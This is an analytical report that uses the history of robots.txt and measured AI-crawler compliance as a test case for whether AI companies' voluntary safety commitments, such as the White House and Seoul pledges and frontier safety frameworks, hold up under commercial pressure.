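# What the fate of robots.txt predicts about voluntary AI safety commitments

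## What robots.txt is, and what AI companies have promised about safety

Robots.txt is a text file that a website owner places at the root of a site to tell crawlers which parts of it they should not fetch. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically, and search engines use them to find out what is on the web. The file cannot stop a crawler. It has an effect only because the people who run crawlers choose to program them to follow it.

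For decades the large search engines chose to obey robots.txt, when they had little to lose by doing so. Then companies began to train AI models on web pages, and they had more to lose by obeying. Several of the companies that now run AI crawlers have also promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and, in extreme cases, not build them at all. No law required these promises when the companies made them, and keeping one could mean holding back a product while a rival sells its own. The history of robots.txt is therefore a test case for whether voluntary commitments hold when companies have more to lose by keeping them.

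### A request in a text file

A small but complete robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/published/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard that engineers know as RFC 9309, specifies how a crawler should read the file. The file has two groups of rules. Each group opens with a user-agent line naming the crawler its rules apply to, and an asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. One group is for GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training text. The single slash in its disallow rule covers every path on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing.

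Any other crawler follows the rules in the asterisk group. It may fetch the home page, because a path that matches no rule is open. It should not fetch /drafts/notes.html, because the disallow rule covers paths that begin with /drafts/. The address /drafts/published/essay.html matches both the allow rule and the disallow rule, so the longer rule applies. The allow rule has 18 characters and the disallow rule has 8, so the page is open. If the owner writes a separate group for a particular crawler, that crawler no longer follows the asterisk group, and the owner has to repeat in the new group any general rule that should still apply to it.

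The defaults mostly allow access. If a site has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch everything, so the protocol treats an owner who has never heard of it as having allowed every crawler. A crawler must assume that the whole site is closed only when the server is failing.

The capitalised MUSTs in RFC 9309 define what counts as following the protocol, but they do not oblige anyone to follow it. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, and add: "These rules are not a form of access authorization." An owner who wants to keep visitors out needs a real security measure, such as a password. Anyone can read robots.txt, so listing closed directories there also reveals where they are. The protocol also has no way of checking a crawler's identity. The operator chooses the name the crawler gives, and rules written for that name no longer match if the operator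 changes it.

### From a mailing list to a standard

Martijn Koster came up with the idea for robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his website, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Illyes, 2024). The original text, *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), is still available on The Web Robots Pages and lists the complaints of the time. Some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others got into endless trees of automatically generated pages, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. These complaints were about load and nuisance, and nobody was yet objecting to what a robot's owner might do with the pages.

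On 30 June 1994, most of the people who wrote robots and others on a mailing list about them agreed on the format. Three days later, Koster (1994) announced *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* and reported that most robots in operation already used it or that support was on its way. He acknowledged that it was "not enforced by anybody", that no standards body backed it, and that he could not guarantee every robot would use it. The rule therefore began as a promise by most of the people it restrained.

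That first version had only disallow lines. Koster added the allow line in a later, stricter draft, which he introduced in *RFC, draft 1* as closer to what he should have written in 1994. The draft did not become a standard, and the protocol remained an informal convention for more than twenty years. In 2019 Google, working with Koster and other search engines, submitted a new draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Google (2019) put the number of websites relying on the protocol by then at about half a billion. The IETF published *Robots Exclusion Protocol (REP)* in September 2022. Three of its four authors worked at Google, which runs crawlers that the protocol covers.

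Not all robots obeyed robots.txt during those decades. eWeek's *No Bots Allowed* compared the file to a "no entry" sign in an open doorway and reported that many robots ignored it. The article was about Bidder's Edge, a company whose robots crawled eBay against eBay's wishes. The larger and more visible operators, however, customarily obeyed robots.txt.

### Three reasons to fetch a page

In 1994 a robot was a program that followed links from page to page. AI companies now fetch pages for at least three purposes, each with its own name in robots.txt.

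A training crawler collects pages that may be used to train a company's models. A search crawler indexes pages so that an AI assistant can find and cite them. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page when a person asks the assistant something. OpenAI calls its versions GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. Site owners can set separate rules for its training and search crawlers, so a newspaper can appear in ChatGPT's search answers and still keep its articles out of training. Anthropic divides its bots the same way. Google promises that its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, "always respect" robots.txt on automatic crawls. For training, it offers site owners a name, Google-Extended, that has no separate crawler. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* explains that owners use this name to tell Google whether pages it has crawled may help train its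 Gemini models.

| Company | Training | Search | User-triggered | Stated policy on robots.txt for user-triggered fetches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Honours the rules |
| Google | Google-Extended (a name only) | Googlebot | Google-Agent and others | Generally ignores the rules |

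The companies differ in the last column. Google and OpenAI argue that their fetchers may ignore robots.txt because a user requested the page. This argument has some merit, since a person who opens a page in a browser does not consult robots.txt, and a program that fetches one page for that person is more like a browser than like a robot working through a whole site. But the website owner sees an automated request for a page that robots.txt disallows, and perhaps no human reader. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, agrees with Google and OpenAI, while TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator says about it, as Search Engine Journal reports. Any figure for how often AI companies obey robots.txt therefore depends heavily on which view the person counting takes.

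The meaning of a disallow line has also expanded. Under the protocol, it covers only what a crawler may fetch, and it was meant to spare servers. AI companies now also read it as a statement about how text may be used, and each company decides how much that statement covers. OpenAI treats a rule against GPTBot as a sign that the site's content should not be used for training. Anthropic reads a rule against ClaudeBot as covering the site's "future materials", which excludes anything ClaudeBot collected before the owner wrote the rule.

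### What the companies promised about safety

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-replication. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to research harms to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate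 change.

Some of the promises are concrete. The one on weights includes limiting access to staff whose jobs require it and running a programme to detect insider threats. Others would be hard to break, such as the commitment "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Where a promise mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any model yet released by anyone. Read literally, it would never apply to a company that stayed behind the leaders. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For that round, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

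The companies faced almost no penalty for breaking their promises. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), also found no enforcement terms, but it identified one indirect risk. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as deceptive. A signatory could therefore get into trouble for misleading the public, but not for building something dangerous. The White House called the commitments a ["bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)](S2), and the companies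 intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the next round of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went further. Nine of the sixteen signatories had already signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable, say how it would stay below them, and publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.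 If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise demands far more than anything in the White House list, but the text leaves the company in charge of nearly every step towards it. The company sets the threshold, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has reached it. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The text contains no penalty. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

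The Seoul signatories each promised a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before Seoul, and twelve existed by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could for instance help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. All twelve frameworks include some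 safeguards on deployment, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

A website owner writes the rules in robots.txt and the crawler's operator decides whether to follow them, whereas an AI company both writes its own safety framework and decides whether to follow it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Revision is sensible in a young science, and the Seoul text allows for it, but it also means that a company can remain in compliance by changing its rules.

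### An experiment that nobody designed

Researchers cannot run an experiment that makes web pages valuable to only half of all crawler operators, so they have to look for a natural experiment, a change they did not arrange that lets them compare behaviour before and after. To show what the change caused, the comparison should include a similar group that the change did not affect, and other influences on behaviour should either stay constant or shift equally for both groups.

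In the history of robots.txt, the incentives of companies that run crawlers changed, but no group was unaffected and could serve as a comparison. Googlebot crawled for search long before anyone wanted pages for chatbots, but Google now trains models on pages that it crawls, so its incentives changed too.

The companies running crawlers also changed, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when search engines adopted the protocol. If compliance fell after they arrived, operators who used to comply may have stopped once complying put them at a disadvantage, or the newcomers may never have complied. The first explanation would give us much more reason to doubt safety commitments, because a company that abandons its own promise under pressure makes every promise of that kind less credible. We can infer little about companies that signed commitments from a newcomer that ignores a custom it never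 agreed to.

Meanwhile, site owners were changing their robots.txt files. Research presented at an Internet Architecture Board workshop indicates that a growing number of publishers use controls against AI training (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026, *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*). An operator that had always ignored robots.txt would commit many more violations as more sites restricted access, even if its conduct stayed the same. The companies' own commitments changed too. OpenAI's documentation used to apply robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well as its other two agents, but OpenAI removed that wording, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. After the edit, fetching a closed page with ChatGPT-User no longer went against OpenAI's stated policy.

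Legal pressure also makes it harder to tell what companies do voluntarily. By June 2026, PPC Land reports, Britain's competition authority had imposed a binding requirement on Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI search features, so Google's later conduct on that point is not evidence about its goodwill. The White House was preparing an executive order while it collected signatures for the safety commitments, so companies may have signed partly in the hope of shaping or softening what came next. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, though they still choose much of what goes in it.

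Narrower comparisons avoid some of these problems. OpenAI runs GPTBot and ChatGPT-User under the same laws and against the same robots.txt files, but it accepts the rules in those files consistently only for GPTBot. Anthropic has much the same commercial reason as OpenAI to fetch a page that a user has asked about, but its stated policy is to follow robots.txt when it does so. A change in the law or a surge in disallow lines cannot explain either difference, because both companies faced the same web on the same day. So far, though, these comparisons cover only stated policies, and server logs are needed to check whether the programs follow them.

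## Why crawlers obeyed, and how AI changed the incentive

Large search companies had little to lose by obeying robots.txt because they and websites needed each other about equally, and because site owners mostly blocked pages that the companies didn't want anyway. AI training made both of these reasons weaker.

### Copies in exchange for visitors

A search engine copied a site's pages into its index. People who searched then clicked through to the site, where the owner could show them advertisements or sell them subscriptions. Conroy calls this a "simple bargain" in *Making AI search smarter* and says it held for nearly 30 years. Crawling put little burden on the sites. Belson and Rhea report in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that the older search crawlers scanned a site's content a couple of times, or less, for each visitor they sent. All three write for Cloudflare, which carries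 the traffic of about a fifth of the web and sells tools for controlling crawlers, so they have a commercial reason to describe the earlier arrangement favorably.

Hardie, who headed NASA's working group of webmasters in the mid-1990s, gives a fuller explanation in *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* (2024). Website owners wanted traffic from search engines, whose operators wanted pages to index, so each side had an interest in the other doing well. Website owners also had ways to back up the request in robots.txt. They could block the internet addresses that a crawler used, or learn to recognise a misbehaving crawler and feed it garbage. If the crawler took confidential information, a regulator might step in.

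Obeying robots.txt could save a crawler's operator money, because some disallow rules keep robots out of calendars that generate new pages endlessly. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) adds that crawlers that respect the file give site owners less reason to adopt hostile countermeasures. Only a handful of search companies crawled the web on a large scale, and site owners knew their crawlers by name. An owner who blocked one of these companies also gave up the visitors it sent.

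### What researchers measured before 2023

Early studies mostly counted the rules that site owners wrote. *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt* (Sun, Zhuang and Giles, 2007) examined 7,593 websites in education, government, news and business and found that use of the file was rising. A companion paper, *Determining Bias to Search Engines from Robots.txt* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2007), reported that owners more often let in the crawlers of popular search engines such as Google and Yahoo. Kolay, D'Alberto and colleagues at Yahoo then ran a similar study of about 6 million sites, *A Larger Scale Study of Robots.txt*. They also found some sites that favoured particular crawlers, but the two leading search engines generally had equal access. Neither result suggests that owners were blocking the crawlers that brought them visitors.

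Fewer researchers tested whether crawlers followed the rules. Sun, Councill and Giles did so in *The Ethicality of Web Crawlers* (2010), using a honeypot, a set of websites built to attract crawlers and record their behaviour. Each site had a different robots.txt file, so the researchers could tell which kinds of rule a crawler broke. Most commercial crawlers received low violation scores, though many consistently broke or misread certain rules. The format had no formal standard at the time, so some of these failures were probably honest mistakes.

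Compliance looked worse across robots as a whole. For *Web Honeypots for Spies*, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California analysed nearly a million requests to their school's library website. They judged 64% of the requests automated and found that 40% did not respect robots.txt, though some of that 40% may have come from people, whom the file does not address. But the honeypot study of commercial crawlers scored each crawler separately, while the library's logs included every request, even those from robots nobody could identify. The gap between known and anonymous operators predates AI training.

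An operator could also openly stop obeying. In April 2017 the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps copies of old web pages, announced that it had stopped consulting robots.txt on US government and military sites and was considering doing the same more broadly. It argued that owners wrote their files for search engines and that the rules suited an archive poorly. For example, when a company closed and the next holder of its web address put up a restrictive file, the archived copies of the old site disappeared from public view. The Archive had no product to sell as a result of the change, but OpenAI and Google now make a similar argument for their user-triggered fetchers.

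### What AI companies take and what they send back

A search engine needs a page so that it can send people there. A company that trains a model wants the text itself and needs little more from the site once it has a copy. Hardie describes this as a reversal. Search engines used to defend themselves against websites that tried to trick them into giving undeserved attention, and now websites have to defend valuable text against crawlers.

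Companies have paid for that value. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They also report that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Part of that rise may come from a change in categories. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) had no category for mixed-purpose crawlers, and it already attributed about 80% of AI crawling to training.

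Cloudflare measures the other half of the exchange with the crawl-to-refer ratio, which is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch divided by the number of visits that arrive from its products. The figures below come from Cloudflare's 2025 analysis and from SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which collects the monthly numbers from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service.

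| Pages crawled per visitor sent | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio has fallen sharply, largely because Claude gained web search and began to show clickable links, but it is still more than a hundred times Google's. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than the traffic it sent. Mistral, a French AI company, crawled 22 pages for each visitor it sent in January 2026, and from August to October it sent no measurable referrals.

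The published ratios are too high by an unknown amount, because Cloudflare counts a visit only if the browser reports where the click came from in the Referer header. Claude's app does not send this header, and Belson and Rhea believe that other apps do not either. Missing headers also account for most of OpenAI's jump in October 2026. On SEOmator's website, 149 of 274 visits from ChatGPT carried the header in one week of September, but only one of 405 did in the last six days of October. If the same share of ChatGPT visits carried the header in July as on that site in mid-September, OpenAI's true ratio for July was nearer 140 than 255. This correction is rough because it relies on a single website, but it still leaves OpenAI's ratio far above Google's.

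The crawl count is also a problem because Cloudflare combines all of a company's crawlers, including training crawlers, which were never meant to send visitors to websites, as PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio* points out. A single month's ratio can mislead too. Google's was 3.8 in January 2025, rose to 22.5 in April and fell back to 5.4 by July.

Google's ratio has held steady since then, but search has changed because Google now places AI-written summaries above many results. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts that the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and in 15% of visits without one. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and the summaries may appear more often on questions that people can settle without clicking. But Cloudflare saw Google's referrals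 to a group of news sites fall by 9% between January and March 2025, when traffic does not normally drop.

Sites still depend on the referrals they get in exchange for being crawled. Google supplied 91% of the referrals that Radar counted in October 2026. Blocking AI crawlers also reduced publishers' weekly traffic by about 7% within six weeks, according to an estimate by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land.

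Meanwhile, site owners had many more crawlers to track. *Is Misinformation More Open* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) lists 63 user agents connected with AI. In 2025, Googlebot made 4.5% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network and the other AI bots together made 4.2%, according to the company's annual review. New crawlers appear faster than owners can learn their names. Mistral's fetcher increased its share of AI-bot requests about 190-fold between June and September 2026, yet it was not among the 40 user agents that robots.txt files most often disallow. Some old remedies have also become less effective. Hardie reported in 2024 that ClaudeBot apparently changed its IP addresses so often that blocking them did not work for long.

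### Owners close the pages that matter

Longpre and colleagues provide the best record of how website owners reacted in the first year. They audited about 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of text that developers use to train models. One sample combined the 2,000 largest sources in each collection, about 3,950 domains after removing overlaps. The other was 10,000 domains drawn at random from the roughly 10 million that appear in all three. For each domain, they retrieved monthly archived copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

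They measured the results in tokens, the word fragments AI developers use to count text. A token counted as restricted if its domain barred at least one of seven organisations from the whole site: five AI developers, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public copy of the web supplies many training collections. Site owners had restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection, and for news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. Because barring any one of the seven was enough to count, no single company was barred from quite that much.

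The timing and targets of the restrictions both point to AI as the reason. Restrictions rose directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, names that site owners could list in robots.txt. Among C4's largest sources, owners blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens and Anthropic from 13.3%, but Google's search crawler from only 1.0%, so they were not rejecting crawling in general.

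The new rules also did not affect text that had already been collected, so a company that obeyed them mostly gave up new text. C4, for example, comes from a crawl in April 2019, so a newspaper that blocked GPTBot in 2023 did not remove its older articles from the collection.

Restrictions kept increasing after the audit ended, though more slowly on popular sites in general. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) tracked popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024 and found a surge of rules against AI crawlers, followed by slower growth. But the share of reputable news sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler kept rising, from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues. By August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites disallowed GPTBot entirely, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training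 Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

Counts from 2026 range from under 1% to nearly 40%, mainly because they cover different kinds of site. SEOmator reports a Cloudflare scan of files from leading domains. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (Andrews) gives a similar count by Zyte, which sells scraping tools. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, tracks publishers on a live page, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. For *Who sets the consent signal*, Lawenda (2026) crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sampled young software and finance companies.

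| Count | Sites covered | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IPTC | 504 publishers | 38.1% close the whole site to GPTBot |
| SEOmator, from Cloudflare | 4,367 files from top domains | 14.6% disallow GPTBot on some or all paths |
| Andrews | 11,100 popular sites | 12.7% disallow at least one AI crawler by name |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-ups | 3.2% block at least one training crawler |
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries | 0.70% to 3.82%, by country, opt out of AI training |

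Most site owners have done nothing, and those who have acted tend to own the text that AI companies want most. In the Zyte count, 64% of newspapers name an AI crawler they want to keep out, and Lawenda found that popular sites opt out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as other sites. Start-ups have little text worth protecting and want AI assistants to find them.

An obedient crawler follows a rule no matter who chose it or why, and some rules are not really the owners' decisions. A single template from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs in Lawenda's count. Shoptet had switched the setting on by default, and without its template the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Andrews found that 27.2% of popular sites block every robot that their files don't name, and the files don't show how many of those owners had AI in mind.

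Before 2023, search companies mostly obeyed robots.txt, but site owners rarely asked them to give up anything valuable. Even in April 2024, after a year of new restrictions, owners had closed only 1% of the text in C4's largest sources to Google's search crawler, and the IPTC found that only 1.2% of publishers blocked Microsoft's. Decades of obedience under those conditions are weak evidence of what a company will do when the closed pages are valuable to it. We should likewise give less weight to a clean record on a safety commitment if the company has never had to give up a valuable product to keep it.

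### When obeying pays

What a company stands to gain by disobeying can be set against what it stands to lose. In a simple model, a company obeys a disallow rule when

*V* < *p* × *L*

*V* is the value to the company of the pages the rule closes. *p* is the chance that someone finds out the company took them, and *L* is the resulting loss to the company, which might include blocked crawlers, lawsuits, publishers who refuse to sign licences and customers who go elsewhere. Economists use the same comparison to explain when a fine deters an offence.

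The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Value *V* | Chance *p* | Loss *L* | *p* × *L* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search company before AI | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Obeys |
| AI company crawling under its own name | 25 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | Obeys |
| AI company crawling anonymously | 25 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Takes the pages |

The pages became 25 times as valuable to both AI companies, and both would lose the same amount if caught. They behave differently only because one is much easier to identify. With these numbers, a company breaks even when its chance of being caught is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5, and it will take the pages if it expects a lower chance than that.

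If only the value of the pages had risen, the search company would also have stopped obeying, since 25 is more than 5. The named AI company still obeys because it has more to lose and is easier to catch, but it would take the pages if they were worth more than 40 to it.

*p* and *L* are fixed in the model, but a company can change both. It can lower *p* by crawling under a false name or getting the pages from somebody else. Poor identification also lowers *p* for companies that do nothing wrong. Cloudflare noted in 2025 that Anthropic lagged in verifying its crawler, which made it easier for impostors to use the name and left Anthropic's own compliance unclear. A company can lower *L* by promising less, as OpenAI did when it dropped ChatGPT-User from its commitment to robots.txt.

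A company's incentive to obey also depends on what its rivals do. If most of them ignore robots.txt, one more offender attracts less blame, so *L* falls. The pages may also become harder to do without if every rival already has them. Obedience could therefore collapse quickly once it starts to decline, even if it had looked stable for years.

A more basic objection is that companies may not calculate like this at all. An engineer may program a crawler to respect robots.txt because that is how people write crawlers, or because ignoring the file seems rude. The two explanations predict different behaviour. A company that obeys out of habit or principle should leave closed pages alone even when nobody can trace the request back to it, while a company that calculates should obey under its own name and take the pages when it can do so anonymously.

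## How often crawlers obey robots.txt

When researchers tested AI crawlers in 2024 and 2025, the best-known companies' training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt, but programs that fetch pages for AI assistants obeyed it much less often. No good estimate exists of how often AI crawlers as a whole obey the file, and several published percentages that seem to measure this measure something else.

Nearly all of the evidence also depends on crawlers identifying themselves accurately. If a company's crawler identifies itself as an ordinary browser, the logs don't show that the company broke a rule.

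### Closing a website to see who comes in

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago built two websites with basic text, images and links. One site's robots.txt disallowed every path for all crawlers, and the other's disallowed every path for AI crawlers, each listed by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025.

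Nine AI crawlers visited the site unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. The researchers could not explain this visit because they hadn't asked ChatGPT to open the site.

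This test was easy to pass, because neither site had much worth taking and the companies gave up almost nothing by obeying. It also left many crawlers untested. The researchers looked for 24 names, but three, including Google-Extended, don't correspond to a crawler. Of the other 21, twelve never visited, including PerplexityBot. They may never have found the sites.

OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that GPTBot uses, so the researchers could check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot was genuine. ByteDance and Anthropic published no such list, so for their crawlers the researchers looked for other people's reports of crawlers using the same name from nearby addresses. The evidence that Bytespider disobeyed robots.txt is therefore a little weaker than the evidence that GPTBot obeyed it.

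Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, observed traffic to 36 websites at their own institution, Duke University, and tested increasingly strict robots.txt files on one of them. The study covers 40 days and 130 bots that gave a name. It scores compliance, with 1 meaning perfect compliance.

| What robots.txt asked | Average compliance |
| --- | --- |
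| Wait between requests (a "crawl delay") | 0.618 |
| Keep to certain paths | 0.314 |
| Fetch nothing | 0.261 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. That would fit the idea that companies weigh what they give up by complying, since a rule to wait only slows a crawler, while a full ban keeps it from every page. It would also be a bad sign for safety commitments, where the strictest promises, such as not building a model at all, require companies to give up the most.

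The three scores are not directly comparable, however, because a crawler can comply with the looser rules by chance. One that visits once an hour satisfies any shorter delay without having read robots.txt, and one that fetches pages at random will fetch some permitted ones. But a crawler that fetches any page violates a ban on all fetching. The average scores could therefore fall as the rules get stricter even if no crawler ever read the file.

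The score for the full ban is the hardest to interpret. When every page is closed, robots.txt is the only file a crawler may fetch, so the score is the share of its requests that go to robots.txt. A crawler that reads the file and leaves scores 1, and one that reads it once and then takes 99 pages scores 0.01. But a crawler that rereads robots.txt before each page scores 0.5, even though it ignored the ban every time, so an average of 0.261 does not mean that crawlers obeyed the ban 26% of the time.

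Crawlers that use false names also distort the score. Suppose GPTBot makes ten requests, all for robots.txt, and an impostor calling itself GPTBot fetches ten pages. Unless someone separates the two, GPTBot's score falls from 1 to 0.5. This probably affects well-known crawlers most, because an impostor gains more by using a name that website operators trust.

A single university's traffic may also be unusual. Its pages attract search engines and academic tools, but AI companies may behave differently on sites where the text is worth more, such as newspapers. One result depends less on how the researchers scored compliance. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt at all, so they could usually obey it only by accident.

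### Companies that promised to obey did better

Kim and colleagues list individual crawlers with their scores under the full ban and record whether each owner has publicly promised to obey robots.txt. The group averages below are this report's own calculations from the rows in the May 2025 preprint, and they give each crawler equal weight regardless of how much it crawled.

| Owner's public position | Crawlers | Mean score under a full ban |
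| --- | --- | --- |
| Promised to obey | 18 | 0.63 |
| Declined to promise | 5 | 0.12 |
| Unknown | 5 | 0.02 |
| All | 28 | 0.43 |

The bottom row is (18 × 0.630 + 5 × 0.121 + 5 × 0.015) ÷ 28. It is well above the study's own average of 0.261, so the overall score depends heavily on which crawlers are included and how they are weighted. The preprint's caption gives the number of crawlers as 26, but the table has 28 rows. The version that Kim and colleagues published at a conference in October 2025 may have different numbers.

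The gap between 0.63 and 0.12 is large, but the groups are small enough that one crawler can change an average substantially. The five crawlers whose owners declined would average 0.12 if one scored 0.6 and the other four scored zero. If one of the five had obeyed perfectly instead of scoring zero, the group's average would have been 0.2 higher.

Even a strong correlation would not show that promising makes a company obey. A company loses nothing by promising what it already intends to do, and has good reason to stay quiet if it plans to ignore robots.txt. Large companies with reputations to protect are also more likely both to document their crawlers and to avoid being caught. The crawler's purpose may also matter. If the owners who declined mostly run programs that fetch pages on a user's behalf, their low scores may reflect a view about whether robots.txt covers such programs.

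The San Diego and Chicago test sites show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Nine crawlers visited, and the companies behind seven of them said in their documentation that those crawlers obey robots.txt. Six of the seven did, and the other, ChatGPT-User, made one unexplained visit. Of the two crawlers for which the researchers found no such promise, Meta's obeyed and ByteDance's did not.

Promises help predict which crawlers will obey robots.txt, even if they don't change what the crawlers do. Whether they change behavior matters more to anyone trying to get companies to sign safety commitments. Persuading a reluctant company to sign could make its models safer if the company then feels bound by its promise, but would do very little if a promise only reveals what the company was going to do anyway. We can't tell from the crawler data which is right. That would require comparing the same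 crawler before and after its owner made or withdrew a promise, with the same rules in place on the same sites.

### Pages fetched for a person

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* describes a November 2024 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on sites the researchers ran, where robots.txt banned crawling. Both assistants' crawlers requested robots.txt, found the ban and fetched nothing else.

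Four months later ChatGPT failed a similar test. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues set up a website whose robots.txt allowed ChatGPT-User everywhere except one directory, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. Their server log for 28 March 2025 shows ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and then fetching the disallowed page within the same second. At the time, OpenAI still promised that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, a promise it later dropped.

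OpenAI may have changed the program between the two tests. The program may also have obeyed a ban on a whole site but mishandled a ban on one directory. Or it may have sent both requests almost at once, without waiting to read the answer to the first. The published log covers only one visit, so it proves that a violation happened but can't be used to estimate how often violations occur. It also shows that a company can break a promise about robots.txt while the promise is still on its website.

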